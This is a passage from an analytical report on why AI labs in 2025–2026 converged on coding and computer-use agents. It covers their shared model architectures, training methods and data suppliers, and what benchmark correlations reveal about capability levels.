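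In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did well on leaderboards, Altman declared a "code red" and set other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI turned to coding in response to the threat from Anthropic. OpenAI's priorities seem to have followed whichever rival was gaining on it, which looks like imitation. But the company was also partly returning to an old market, since its first commercial product, in 2020, was a service for developers and businesses.

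PYMNTS, The Decoder, Quartz and Tech Brew all retell the Journal's report of the March meeting, so their accounts amount to one source. The Journal drew on Simo's remarks and on current and former employees who are not named in the retellings. PYMNTS quotes Simo as doubting that "declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense", while The Decoder's shortened quotation has her saying the opposite, so one of the two is unreliable on this detail.

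Computer use gained much less from the change than coding did. OpenAI had folded Operator into ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, and The Decoder reports that agent mode lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for. By spring 2026, OpenAI had good evidence that customers wanted a coding agent, but weak evidence that they wanted an agent to operate a browser for them.

### Google DeepMind forms a coding team

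A month later, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a team to improve Gemini's programming, led by Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led pre-training for the company's models. The team was to work on long, complex tasks such as writing software from scratch, which require a model to read many files and work out what the user wants. According to The Decoder, Google formed the team partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better.

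Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind technology chief Koray Kavukcuoglu were directly involved. Brin wrote in a memo that Google "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", and he required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex tasks. Google ranks teams by how much they use Jetski, its internal coding tool.

Brin also told employees that better coding skills were a step towards AI that can improve itself, because a strong coding agent combined with AI that handles mathematics and experiments could automate much of an AI researcher's work. Google would have had this reason to pursue coding even if Anthropic had not been ahead, so Anthropic's lead may explain Google's urgency better than its choice of target.

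Unlike OpenAI, Google does not appear to have closed anything to make room. As far as is known, the work took up the time of senior people, including a leader of pre-training, and the reorganisation caused disruption. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (21 April 2026) reported that Google was also trying to bring together some of its separate coding projects.

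The evidence about Google is somewhat broader than the evidence about OpenAI, because two news organisations reported on Google's worries. But both relied on unnamed sources, and they may have spoken to some of the same people. The heise article *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* does not independently confirm the team because, like The Decoder, it retells The Information's report.

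### xAI and Meta turn to coding

xAI's Grok Build was the company's first move into professional coding, and Bloomberg described it as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic. Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build* reports that xAI at first offered it only to subscribers paying $300 a month. The lab that never built Musk's system for science and mathematics had now also entered the market in which Anthropic was doing best.

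*Life After Llama* reports that Meta's first Muse Spark model led on some health tests and on some that combined text with images, but fell short in coding and agent work. Meta then developed Muse Code alongside the next versions of the model, putting effort into a field where it trailed rather than specialising in health, where it already had an advantage. In Raman and colleagues' model, laggards have to behave this way to catch up.

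Meta moved into coding without dropping its other aims. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported in September that the company was still working on agents for personal use.

### Why these tasks attract investment

The most obvious reason is revenue. Willison, citing Anthropic, reports that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by 2 December 2025, about nine months after its launch. Coding agents also use far more computing power per customer than chatbots, because they read files, run tests and try again many times. Willison notes that a $200 monthly subscription can be a substantial discount for people who give these agents difficult work. Such customers are valuable to a company that sells access to models.

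The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model* reports that Anthropic was aiming for revenue of up to $34.5 billion by 2027, up from a projected $3.7 billion in 2025. No similar sales figure supports the investment in computer use, and the experience with ChatGPT's agent mode suggests that demand for computer use was weaker, at least at first.

Coding also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check much of the work without a person reading and grading each attempt. *Introducing Codex* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind its cloud coding agent, by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, and that the model can run tests repeatedly until they pass. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, argues that this kind of training gave so much capability for its cost in 2025 that labs used computing power for it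 that they had meant for pre-training.

Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain, so OpenAI also trained codex-1 to match human style and code reviewers' preferences. Computer use is even harder to check. A lab can't practise by placing thousands of orders in real shops, so somebody has to build replica websites first.

The availability of data is the reason that needs the most qualification. Programmers have published a vast amount of code, but few people publish recordings of themselves doing computer tasks such as filling in forms. Even for coding, finished code doesn't record how someone found a bug, or how they corrected an agent that had misunderstood them. Coding products can supply records of both. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says the goal of Claude Code is to learn how developers use the model, so that the company can improve later models.

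Meta offers developers a discount in exchange for this kind of data. Muse Spark 1.2 normally costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Willison reports that the prices fall to $0.10 and $0.20 for developers who let Meta use their data to improve its products. Meta thus gives up more than 90% of the price to get the data, though it may also see the discount as a way to win customers from its rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Axios that uptake of the cheaper option was strong.

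Labs also employ many programmers, so they can use the coding tools they build. At launch, Anthropic described Claude Code as "indispensable for our team" and reported that it had completed in one pass some tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. OpenAI's engineers used Codex for repetitive work such as renaming and writing tests. AI accounts for around 50% of code at Google, according to a figure that heise attributes to Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi.

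A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean research speeds up by the same amount, because engineers still have to decide what to build and check the result, and experiments take time to run. But even a modest speedup could help an AI lab develop its next model, which would make a coding assistant worth more to the lab than an equally good legal or medical one. That gives every lab a reason to train its models to code, whatever its customers want.

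Computer use attracts labs for a different reason, the range of work it could reach. Many programs have no API, a connection through which other software can send instructions directly, and computer use doesn't need one. When Amazon launched Nova Act, it argued that most agents could handle only tasks that APIs fully covered, and that few tasks were fully covered. Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2024, when it described teaching Claude general computer skills instead of building a separate tool for each task.

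Meta's *Build with Muse Spark* describes a small demonstration in which the model is told to find and play Minesweeper on a Linux desktop, with no directions about where to click. The same setup can operate other programs if the user changes the instruction. Amazon reported that early versions of Nova Act seemed to succeed at web games without any experience of video games. The companies chose these examples themselves, so the examples are better evidence of what the companies hope for than of how reliably the skill transfers to other tasks.

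Coding has all of these advantages, including range, since an agent that can write programs can also automate much other computer work. Computer use also covers a wide range of tasks, but so far it has less proven revenue and less ready-made data, and its results are harder to check. This may be why companies reorganised in 2026 to improve their coding rather than their browser agents.

### The tests that companies report

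A company's choice of benchmarks also indicates its targets. The table lists the benchmarks for coding, computer use and related agent work that appear in several launch announcements.

| Launch | Date | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, TAU-bench |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | WebVoyager |
| OpenAI, Operator | January 2025 | WebArena, WebVoyager |
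| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, TAU-bench |
| Amazon, Nova Act | March 2025 | ScreenSpot, GroundUI Web |
| OpenAI, Codex | May 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, internal software tasks |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, GDPval-AA v2, JobBench and others |

Anthropic and OpenAI both used SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real problems in existing software. OpenAI and Google both used WebVoyager, a test of tasks on real websites. Anthropic included OSWorld in its first computer-use launch. Meta's *Muse Spark* includes the second version of OSWorld among its tests and compares Meta's model with the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared test encourages convergence because it gives every company the same definition of success and shows clearly who is behind.

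Amazon and OpenAI both worked on computer use, but they set themselves different tasks. Amazon pointed out that the best models completed 30% to 60% of high-level browser tasks, which it considered too unreliable to be useful. It aimed instead for more than 90% success on small steps that trip up other models, such as picking a date or closing a pop-up, and let developers combine the steps into longer jobs. OpenAI wanted Operator to handle a whole errand from a plain request.

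Coding agents vary in a similar way. Swaminathan and Singh's *Introducing Kiro* addresses the gap between a quick prototype, for which nobody has recorded the model's decisions, and software fit for real use. The first cloud version of Codex worked alone on a well-defined task for between 1 and 30 minutes. If labs agree only on "coding" in general, their models could still have different strengths within it.

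Companies also choose which results to publish, and they have a reason to pick tests they do well on. Two companies could train for the same work and report different tests, or both report a popular test that neither had trained for. The lists of reported tests are therefore weaker evidence of what companies are aiming for than a decision to move staff or computing power.

### How well the targets match the labour market

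AI companies often describe the work they train for as economically valuable, but coding, where they concentrate, is not the work the economy spends most on. Software developers are a small, well-paid minority of workers. Many more people work in shops, hospitals, schools, kitchens, warehouses and on building sites, and much of their work requires hands or physical presence.

The tests in the 2024 and 2025 launches reflect little of this. They mainly involve repairing software, completing tasks on websites and operating desktop programs. TAU-bench is a partial exception because it covers customer service for a retailer and an airline, and customer service employs many people outside software. None of those tests covers caring for a patient, teaching a class or managing a team. Meta's newer list covers more ordinary office work, with GDPval-AA v2 for knowledge work and JobBench for the use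 of professional tools.

Total pay in an occupation is a poor guide to what a lab could earn there, because agents can do more of the work in some occupations than in others. Suppose one occupation has a million workers earning $150,000 a year, and another has ten million earning $50,000. Total pay is $150 billion in the first and $500 billion in the second. If an agent can do 30% of the work in the first and only 3% in the second, the work it can do is worth $45 billion and $15 billion respectively. The smaller occupation is the better target, even though the larger one matters more to the economy. These numbers are invented, but they show how a lab could neglect most of the labour market and still choose the work that could earn it the most.

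A lab's existing customers also influence which work looks valuable to it. Anthropic used data on Claude's users to estimate which occupations benefited from it, then refined Claude 3.7 Sonnet for that work, according to Techzine's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers as much reasoning as you want*. Programmers had adopted these models early. Training for existing users would make the models better at programming and attract more programmers, whose use would make coding look even more important. Even a large occupation would barely appear in the data if few of its members had tried the models.

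Several of the examples companies chose for computer use are not paid work. OpenAI suggested that Operator could order groceries and make memes, and Amazon built an agent to order a salad every Tuesday. These tasks may save people time, but few people would pay as much for them as a software company pays for a working bug fix. "Economically valuable" describes coding fairly well, if it means valuable to the customers a lab can reach now, but for computer use it reflected a hope that the same skill would later be useful in offices.

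### Where the labs' choices still differ

Labs still build other things. Google invests in images and video, and its Nano Banana and Veo models were among the best known in 2025. It has also built Genie 2, a world model (a system that simulates an environment) that can turn a single image into a 3D world for a player or an AI agent to explore. Anthropic, by contrast, had released no image generator by the end of 2025, which Willison took as further evidence that it was concentrating on tools for professional work.

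When OpenAI let ChatGPT users edit pictures by describing the changes they wanted, 100 million people signed up in a week. Anthropic stayed out of images despite this consumer demand. A company with less computing power may have to choose which products to build, and may prefer fewer customers who pay more. Google can draw on its own chips and the rest of its business to pursue more products at once.

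Mathematics also divided the labs, at least for a time. Anthropic said it had trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat less for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more for the tasks businesses use these models for. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic, which began with software customers, has since added scientific discovery as a target, one more often associated with DeepMind. It has committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up discovery with AI.

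These cases fit the shared-targets explanation if it means only that labs share some of their targets. Their models should then differ most in video, images and simulated worlds. Some of these differences may be temporary, as OpenAI's retreat from Sora suggests, because a project that loses computing power to other projects at one company may survive at another.

### From targets to capabilities

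Announcement dates do not predict which company's agent became best. Google showed Jules more than two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, but sixteen months later Google's own researchers thought Anthropic was ahead. Google may have put too little into Jules, divided its effort between competing projects, or used a method that worked less well for coding, and we can't tell which from the launch date.

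A launch also reveals little about training, because a company can build a coding product around a general model and change only the software that lets the model read files and run commands. OpenAI's *This week's launches*, however, states that GPT-4.1 was trained for developers' uses, including coding, and the documents on codex-1 describe the tasks and how the model learned from them. These statements are much stronger evidence that coding was a training target than the existence of Codex is.

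The redirections of 2026 come close to testing what happens when a lab publicly changes its target, but other things changed at the same time. OpenAI freed computing power by closing Sora. Google moved an experienced leader onto coding and, according to The Information's sources, relied more on models trained on its internal code, which looks very different from the public code used to train most coding agents. If Gemini's coding improved afterwards, the cause might be the new target, the people, the data or progress that would have happened anyway.

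## How different the labs' methods and training inputs are

The labs that publish their research methods use largely the same method, although the shared-targets explanation assumes that labs' methods differ. Most of these labs are Chinese and release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test results and safety evaluations for their main models but rarely disclose a model's size, architecture or training data, so outsiders can only estimate how much their methods differ.

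### One recipe with variations

Almost all leading language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and a step called attention in each layer lets each token take in information from earlier tokens. Many recent models also contain a mixture of experts, a set of small networks, only a few of which process each token. Raschka (2025) found in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that open-weight models had more or less converged on combining mixtures of experts with some form of attention that needs less computation.

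Three models from 2026 show how much the labs' methods and training inputs still differ. DeepSeek describes the first in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe the second in *GLM-5* (2026). The third is Kimi K3, from Moonshot, which publishes under the name Kimi. The details of K3 come from Kimi's model card and launch post, and from *Kimi K3*, a third party's research notes.

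| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (total / used per token) | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 744 billion / 40 billion | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion |
| Attention | Compresses earlier tokens, with two kinds of layer alternating | Selects the most relevant earlier tokens | Fixed-size memory in 69 of 93 layers |
| Optimizer | Muon for most parameters | Muon, split by attention head | Muon, split by attention head |
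| Reinforcement learning | Separate specialists for each domain | Reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use | Nine specialists, by domain and effort |
| Final merging stage | On-policy distillation | On-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |

The largest difference is in attention. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To process token t, ordinary attention compares its query qₜ with the key kᵢ of every earlier token i, then averages the values vᵢ, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The millionth token therefore needs about a million comparisons, and the model has to keep all the earlier keys and values in memory.

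Half of DeepSeek's layers compress every 4 tokens into one entry, then use only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other layers compress every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries, which is about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. GLM-5 selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one and doesn't compress them in this way.

Moonshot's change is more radical. As codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, most of K3's layers use linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns the matches into weights adding up to 1. The output can then be rearranged:

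Σᵢ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ = qₜᵀ (Σᵢ kᵢ vᵢᵀ) = qₜᵀ S

The matrix S doesn't depend on the query, so the model can add each token to it once and discard the key and value. In K3, S is a 128-by-128 matrix however long the text is, so it can't keep more than 128 keys fully separate, and later tokens blur earlier ones. K3 reduces the blurring by fading old entries and, before writing a new one, erasing what a similar key had stored. It also keeps ordinary attention over a compressed memory in about every fourth layer.

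The GLM-5 team had the same aim as K3's but rejected linear attention after testing it. They converted half the layers of a trained 9-billion-parameter model, and its score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell from 75.3 to 64.0 at 128,000 tokens. A simplified version scored 67.0. When they converted another model to DeepSeek's selective attention, it lost only 0.35 points at that length. But they used an older form of linear attention than K3's and added it to a finished model, which may be harder than designing a model around it.

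All three labs were trying to process long texts more efficiently. DeepSeek reports that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation and 10% of the attention memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. Kimi (2026) claims that changes to architecture, data and training together make K3's scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as that of K2, its earlier model. DeepSeek and the GLM-5 team both link more efficient attention to agents, which produce very long records of their own work. Because they share this goal, the labs have moved their methods in the same direction, though their specific techniques differ.

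Labs that choose linear attention may settle on a similar share of full-attention layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median share of one quarter across seven hybrid models from 2026, close to K3's 24 out of 93. This doesn't establish that a quarter is best, because the sample is small and labs could have copied the ratio from each other.

The learning algorithms are closer still. DeepSeek and the GLM-5 team both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from how each compares with the group. An attempt with reward R gets the score

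A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose GLM-5 makes 32 attempts at a problem and 8 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely in proportion to these scores. If all 32 attempts succeed or all fail, comparing them provides no training signal, so the choice of problems matters a great deal.

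GLM-5's version of GRPO also ignores a token if the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model assign it probabilities that differ by more than a factor of two. Raschka lists a dozen such modifications to GRPO and found that some of them stopped bad updates from ruining his own training runs. The modifications make the same algorithm more reliable, so two labs that use different versions of GRPO don't have very different methods.

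All three labs finish with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and the lab trains the student towards the probabilities a teacher model gives to the same tokens. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.6, training makes that token more likely. Each lab uses its own models as teachers. DeepSeek and Moonshot use the technique to combine specialist models, while the GLM-5 team uses it to recover skills the model lost in later stages of training.

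The differences between closed labs could be larger. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) They think Google used less than 5% as much computing power to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pre-train it, and still relatively little to post-train Gemini 3. If they are right, two labs with similar products divided their effort between pre-training and post-training very differently. That difference, along with how much priority Google gave to coding, might explain Google's later lag in agentic coding.

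### Where differences begin

Sutskever believes that models from different companies are similar because of pre-training. When Patel asked him why they are so similar even if their datasets don't overlap, he replied that the datasets may overlap more than they seem to. He said that pre-trained models are "pretty much the same" because they learn from the same data, and that differences begin to appear in RL and post-training, where each company comes up with its own tasks.

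Sutskever reasons that labs have little choice about pre-training data, because they need as much as they can get and so take nearly everything. For RL, they have to decide which tasks to build, and there are far more possible environments than any lab could use. But he also suspects that researchers take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on at release. If several labs design environments with the same benchmarks in mind, RL could make their models more alike, even though it gives labs more choice than pre-training does.

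The open-weight labs' reports are consistent with his view of pre-training but can't confirm it. DeepSeek describes its corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens only by category, listing mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other high-quality material. The GLM-5 team lists much the same categories for its 28.5 trillion tokens. Neither list shows how many documents the two corpora share.

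Labs can reach similar levels of capability with very different amounts of data. The South Korean company SKT reports in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) that it trained a 688-billion-parameter model on about 8.2 trillion tokens of pre-training data, a quarter of the amount used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that the model is competitive with leading open-weight models. Korean is one of the areas where it leads, which suggests that the choice of data can affect where a model is strong. But A.X K2 is part of a national AI programme, so strong performance in Korean was presumably also a goal.

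Labs have also begun to make deliberate choices before post-training. During mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and post-training, DeepSeek adds records of agents at work. The GLM-5 team collected about 10 million pairs of software problems and linked code changes for the same stage. Sutskever's division is less clear than it was, because a lab's targets now shape some of the training before RL.

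### Labs that reject the recipe

A few labs use distinctly different methods, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several of them. AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, is pursuing world models that predict what will happen next in a compressed, abstract form rather than pixel by pixel or word by word. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a model of this type that Meta built, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion and has no plans yet to earn revenue.

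World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, has built an interactive video generator called the Real-Time Frame Model. Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million. Its chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. These world models need video of people doing ordinary things, which is much harder to collect than text, so some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

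Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, is trying to build AI that learns from experience without human text. It has raised over $1 billion but has no product. Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, where AlphaZero learned chess without studying any human games and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. But AlphaZero's success at chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, doesn't show that the method would work for tasks such as designing software for a customer who isn't sure what they want.

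Continual learning would let a model keep learning after release. The main obstacle is that training on new material makes a model forget some of what it learned before, and Raschka saw no substantial breakthrough by the end of 2025. SSI is one of the companies aiming for continual learning. Sutskever told Patel that SSI's technical approach differed from other companies', but that SSI was still finding out whether its ideas about generalisation were correct.

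Diffusion models for text start with a rough or hidden version of a whole passage and refine many tokens at once, instead of writing them one at a time. The largest released by the end of 2025, LLaDA 2.0, had 100 billion parameters and performed about as well as Qwen3 30B, a conventional model less than a third of its size. Google had announced Gemini Diffusion, which Raschka expected to be fast and useful for code completion, but not as good as Google's best models. Code completion means filling in the next few lines as a programmer types, which is a much narrower task than working through a repository for hours, as an agent does.

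We can't learn from most of these labs whether different methods lead to the same capabilities, because the labs also have different targets. If AMI Labs produced a model that guided robots well but wrote poor code, the cause could be its method, its focus on robots, or its training on video instead of text. These choices also depend on each other, since someone who wants to control robots has a good reason to prefer a world model. A useful comparison would need a lab that tried to build a coding agent with an unusual method.

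Unreasonable Labs came close to such a comparison on one task. The company combines a language model with symbolic reasoning, which works on explicit concepts and rules, and sells its system as a source of scientific hypotheses. It reports that an engineer asked the system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and got a scaly lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced files for something similar that looked passable to them, though they had no engineering training. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so both systems may have learned the idea from the same literature.

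### Kimi K3, an exception built for coding

Kimi K3 is a better test because Moonshot changed most of the attention layers and aimed at the same tasks as its rivals. The table gives results from K3's model card, which compares it with the strongest models Anthropic and OpenAI had released by July 2026. The first three benchmarks cover coding and the last two cover computer use.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
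|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 84.8 | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

K3 is level with the closed models on two of the tests and clearly behind on OSWorld 2.0. Its lead on SWE-Marathon is doubtful, because safeguards sent 35% of Claude Fable 5's tasks to a fallback model. The models were also run with different harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. This hardly mattered for K3 on DeepSWE, where it scored 67.3 with the official leaderboard's harness. According to codepointer, the research company Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and gave K3 an overall score of 57.1, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

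DeepSeek's approach to attention also works well for coding. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model scores 74.2 on the same version of DeepSWE, level with the 74.0 it gives for Anthropic's newer Opus 5. The previous Flash model scored 54.4, so the gap between DeepSeek's successive models is about three times the gap between K3 and V4.1-Flash. The kind of attention a lab uses evidently doesn't determine how well its model codes.

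That supports the claim that different methods can reach the same capability, but only for one part of the method. K3 still predicts text, and it shares its mixture-of-experts design, optimizer and final merging stage with its open-weight rivals. A diffusion model or a system trained without human text would be a much harder test of the claim, and neither has yet come close to matching the leading coding agents.

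### The inputs that labs share

If the labs' methods are largely alike, their training inputs might be too. Shared inputs could then explain why the models are similar, even if the labs had different targets.

Public data is the most obvious shared input, and for coding much of it comes from GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. To make an RL task from this data, a lab can find a change that fixed a problem and restore the code to its state before the fix. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that began with 450,000 proposed changes and kept 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, and the GLM-5 team built more than 10,000 software environments from real projects.

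Labs that filter the same site in similar ways will probably keep many of the same projects, though no one has published how much they overlap. We expect their models to be strongest in popular programming languages with well-tested code, and to share weaknesses where public code is scarce. Private code would make the models less alike, which may be one reason it is valuable. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire failed startups just to get their code for environments.

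RL environments bought from suppliers are a second common input. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell them. Some of these companies hire developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, a few hundred copies would cost several million dollars, so a large lab could easily match a rival's purchases.

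Kourabi and Patel estimate that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers of training environments and is often a new company's first customer. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Google leaves purchases to individual research teams, which have concentrated on coding and computer use. Kourabi and Patel also think that Surge, which recruits experts to write and grade tasks, sells to Moonshot and Zhipu AI as well as to Western labs. They believe that access to such environments greatly helped the Chinese labs improve their models in 2025.

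Labs that share a supplier don't necessarily get the same environments, because most environment companies sell under exclusive contracts and have between one and three customers. Kourabi and Patel contrast this market with pre-training, where everyone had access to the same data. Their contrast fits Sutskever's view that models begin to differ in RL. Suppliers could still spread their ways of writing and grading tasks, or build copies of the same popular websites for different customers. If so, we would expect models from labs that share a supplier to be unusually alike and to have the same trouble on sites that nobody copied. Most figures for this trade are outside estimates, but the GLM-5 team confirms that it developed some of its mathematics and science problems with external suppliers.

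A lab's orders from a data supplier can also reveal what the lab is aiming for. When Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, several labs largely stopped buying from it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they most wanted.

Published papers are the best-documented way for methods to spread. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's selective attention, and its team needed only 20 billion tokens of training to adapt the model to it, while DeepSeek used 943.7 billion. K3's compressed attention comes from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek took a technique for stabilising training from OpenAI. The GLM-5 and K3 teams also made the same change to Muon, applying it separately to each attention head, though they may have thought of it independently.

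Papers can also spread goals between labs. SKT's report on A.X K2 says that agentic ability increasingly defines the frontier, citing the DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and GLM teams. But labs can use a shared technique, such as more efficient attention, for very different purposes. So borrowing from papers should make labs' methods more alike, but it won't necessarily give their models the same strengths or errors.

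Staff who change labs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Tim Brooks worked on Sora at OpenAI, led Google DeepMind's work on world models, and then moved to Meta. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, recently left DeepMind for OpenAI to study new architectures. If such moves matter, a lab should start to resemble a new employee's former lab in ways it couldn't have learned from that lab's published papers. No good figures exist for the size of this effect, and people can also leave to work differently, as Silver did when he founded Ineffable.

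Distillation from a rival's model could have the strongest effect and leave the most distinctive trace, because the student model would pick up the rival model's errors and turns of phrase. Public technical reports mainly describe distillation from a lab's own models, so they reveal little about how common copying between rivals is. Some copying may be accidental, since web pages now contain text written by other labs' models. DeepSeek removes mass-produced text from its web data, which should reduce accidental copying.

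The GLM-5 team says that for mathematics and science, it chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. The rival models' abilities therefore affected which problems GLM-5 trained on, even where it never trained on their answers. If the rivals couldn't solve a type of problem, GLM-5 would get less training on it, and all three models could end up weak at the same types of problem.

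Of these inputs, public code and published papers have the strongest evidence behind them. The supplier trade is clearly large, but exclusive contracts make its effect on how similar the labs are uncertain. Nobody has measured how much staff moves or copying between rivals contribute.

### Whether buying skills shows that models generalise badly

In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel takes labs' purchases of training environments as evidence that they expect their models to remain poor at generalising, meaning at applying what they have learned to new tasks. Labs pay to teach models how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, because people don't rehearse every program they might ever need. If models aren't about to learn that way, he argues, then human-level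 AI isn't close.

Some people reply that labs need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have worked on for decades without success. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so labs must be buying that skill for its own sake.

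Another objection is that training a model in a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it again for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but says most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular company. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI lab could train a model to do this, but it isn't worth building a new training process for every small task in every laboratory.

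A reader commenting on the essay replies instead that training in enough varied environments might produce general skill at acting in new situations, much as pre-training on varied text produced general knowledge. The commenter also imagines a large group of AI agents that identifies a skill it lacks, builds environments for it and trains on them. Such a group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because thousands of copies could collect it at once. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for every skill, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

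The purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because a lab may profit from an environment even if its models generalise well. Suppose a model can already complete 80% of orders on a shopping site, and practice on a $20,000 copy raises that to 90%. That would halve the failures, which would easily be worth the price for a popular product. The purchase would show that generalisation was incomplete, but most of the skill would still have come from elsewhere. Labs also need revenue now, and customers pay for good slides.

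If Patel is right, the capabilities of a lab's models should depend on which training inputs the lab buys, and labs that buy for coding and computer use will become alike in those fields without becoming alike in others. The commenter's view implies that these choices should matter less as labs buy inputs for more skills, because training on many skills would also improve the ones that nobody bought inputs for. Testing which view is right requires experiments that control what a model trains on.

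## What benchmarks and leaderboards show about levels and profiles

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This makes their capability levels fairly easy to compare but their capability profiles harder to see. Two models can look alike because they have the same strengths, or only because both are newer and better than most other models.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as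 its rank on another coding test does.

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. If three new models finish in exactly opposite orders on two tests, their rank correlation is −1. Adding five older models that finish in the same order on both tests, all below the new ones, raises the correlation across all eight to about 0.90, even though the new models' results haven't changed.

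Epoch AI warns that benchmarks can correlate highly because the models compared span a wide range of ability. One of its benchmarks, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only about five models in common, and with so few, two unrelated tests would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. High correlations across the whole history of these models are therefore poor evidence that rival models from the same month are alike.

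Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number for its level. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index to its expected score. This puts models on one scale even if their scores come from different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

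### General capability and "Claudiness"

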